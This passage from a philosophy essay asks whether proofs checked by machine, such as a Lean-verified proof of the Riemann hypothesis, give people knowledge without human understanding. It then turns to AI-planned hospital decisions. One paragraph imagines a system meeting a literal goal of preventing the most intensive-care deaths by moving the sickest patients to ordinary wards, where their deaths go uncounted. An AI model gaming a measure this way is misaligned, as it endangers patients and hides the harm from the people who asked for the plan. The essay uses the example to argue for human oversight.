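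Even a failed proof can supply such ideas. When Percy Heawood found the gap in Kempe's argument that four colours are always enough, he saw that the same method did prove it for five. This fits Weatherall and Wolfson's claim, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, that a proof can have value for knowledge without being formally correct. They also argue that formal correctness doesn't guarantee that value.

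### Must a proof be intelligible?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in their essay on the Riemann proof, which they call an "empty triumph". Like Easwaran, who proposed that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, they stress that a proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They argue that a proof can do this only if people can grasp it and share it with each other. Nobody can yet grasp the Riemann code as a whole, so on this view it doesn't do what mathematicians need from a proof, and people who accept the theorem are taking it on trust.

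Mathematicians who followed earlier proofs could believe the conclusions without relying on experts, but people who trust the Lean code cannot. A mathematician who has worked through Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes would keep her belief even if every expert changed their mind. Someone who believed the Riemann hypothesis because Lean had checked a proof of it would have to give up that belief, or at least suspend it, if the experts announced that Lean was broken.

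The best objection starts from a puzzle De Toffoli and Duede discuss themselves, which is that published proofs establish theorems surprisingly well despite being full of gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation is that an expert could, with enough work, turn a good proof into a complete formal one. If a readable proof justifies belief because it could be turned into a formal proof, it would be strange if the formal proof itself didn't justify belief. De Toffoli and Duede can reject the standard explanation, and they do suggest that mathematicians may need a new ideal of proof, but then they need another explanation of why readable arguments with gaps are so dependable.

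It also isn't clear that readable proofs free people from relying on others. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians have to trust each other when they use tools from outside their own field. No individual has checked the whole classification of finite simple groups, but one person with a powerful enough computer can run a checker on the whole Riemann proof. She would be trusting a machine instead of other people, though Detlefsen and Luker might add that she would be trusting her own memory if she spent years reading the classification.

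Teller's point about students also applies, because a proof is intelligible only to particular people at a particular time. Since Alpöge's release, readers have gained Sernau's shorter version and the map in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. If a proof had to be intelligible to count as a proof, the hypothesis would gradually become proved as more people studied the argument. It is more natural to say that Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026 and that people are slowly coming to understand the proof.

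Yu and Jia propose a weaker requirement, that every proof should have at least one simplified version that a given reader can realistically examine, with some measure of how much meaning it has lost. A reader might see the outline and the main steps, with a short checksum in place of each omitted part. They admit that nobody has a standard way to measure lost meaning, and that some proofs may have no version that is both faithful and simple enough. The checksums would show only that nobody had altered the omitted parts, so a machine would still have to check that those parts were valid.

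De Toffoli and Duede's argument is therefore a better account of what mathematicians want than of what they need in order to know a theorem. But people who understand a proof have a kind of security that a machine's verdict can't give them. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, observe that one wrong sign can invalidate a long argument. Readers who can see the strategy, and how it resembles strategies that have worked before, have reason to expect that someone can repair the error. Someone who knows only that a kernel accepted the proof has no such reason, so if the kernel turned out to be faulty, she couldn't say whether the theorem was still likely to be true.

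Understanding also helps people settle disputes. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed to have shown that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument, and he agreed and withdrew the claim. Tymoczko had imagined a similar case in which nobody could find such a flaw, because a supercomputer reports that arithmetic is inconsistent and its proof is too long and complex for anyone to understand. He asked whether people would believe the computer or decide that the evidence for its reliability was too weak. Rejecting the report would be reasonable at first, since a bug is far more likely than a contradiction in arithmetic. If a dozen independent checkers then confirmed the proof, people would have to take the contradiction seriously without knowing which part of mathematics to change.

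### When a decision needs more than the answer

Knowing that a conclusion is true, without understanding why, is enough when people have chosen the question in advance and only the answer affects what they do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They knew that it relieved pain, which was all they needed to know to treat a patient with a headache.

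The Riemann proof has uses of this kind. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers doesn't need random picks. Any number n that isn't prime must then have a witness no larger than 2(ln n)². For a 617-digit number this is about four million, so a computer can determine whether the number is prime by trying every candidate. A programmer can use this result without knowing why the hypothesis is true, and the same goes for the many other theorems that mathematicians have proved by assuming it.

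It is different when someone wants to apply a result to a case it doesn't quite cover. Klowden and Tao point out that readers use the story of a proof, such as which steps mattered most, to judge how far the argument will generalise. The hospital is in this position if a different virus arrives in January. The director knows that the plan was good for the winter everyone expected, but to adapt it she has to know which parts of the argument for it depended on that expectation. If the beds were for patients with pneumonia and the new virus mostly causes kidney failure, the hospital may need dialysis machines instead.

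She could give the system the new facts and ask again. That may well be her best option, but then she is relying on a second answer, about a situation in which the system may have no track record. She also has to notice that something relevant has changed, which is hard if she doesn't know what the plan depended on.

A system can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. Suppose the director asked for the plan that would prevent the most deaths in intensive care. The system could find one that moves the sickest patients to ordinary wards, where their deaths wouldn't be counted. That plan could be the best by the measure she gave, but it isn't what she wanted. Even a perfectly reliable system could produce it, so more evidence of reliability wouldn't help. She would see the problem at once if she came across the transfers in the plan. To do that, she needs to understand how the system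 interpreted the question and roughly how the plan works, which is much less than understanding all 3,000 pages.

People affected by a decision may also have a claim to the reasons. A patient whose hip operation the hospital has postponed asks why, and the director tells him that the system is right 99 percent of the time. That may be true and may even justify the decision, but it doesn't give him a reason he can respond to. If she says instead that the hospital needs his bed for patients with pneumonia, he can reply that his operation doesn't require an overnight stay. Perhaps the plan didn't account for this, in which case the hospital has learned something from him. Or perhaps it did, and the real constraint is a shortage of anaesthetists. The director can tell him that only if somebody at the hospital understands that part of the plan.
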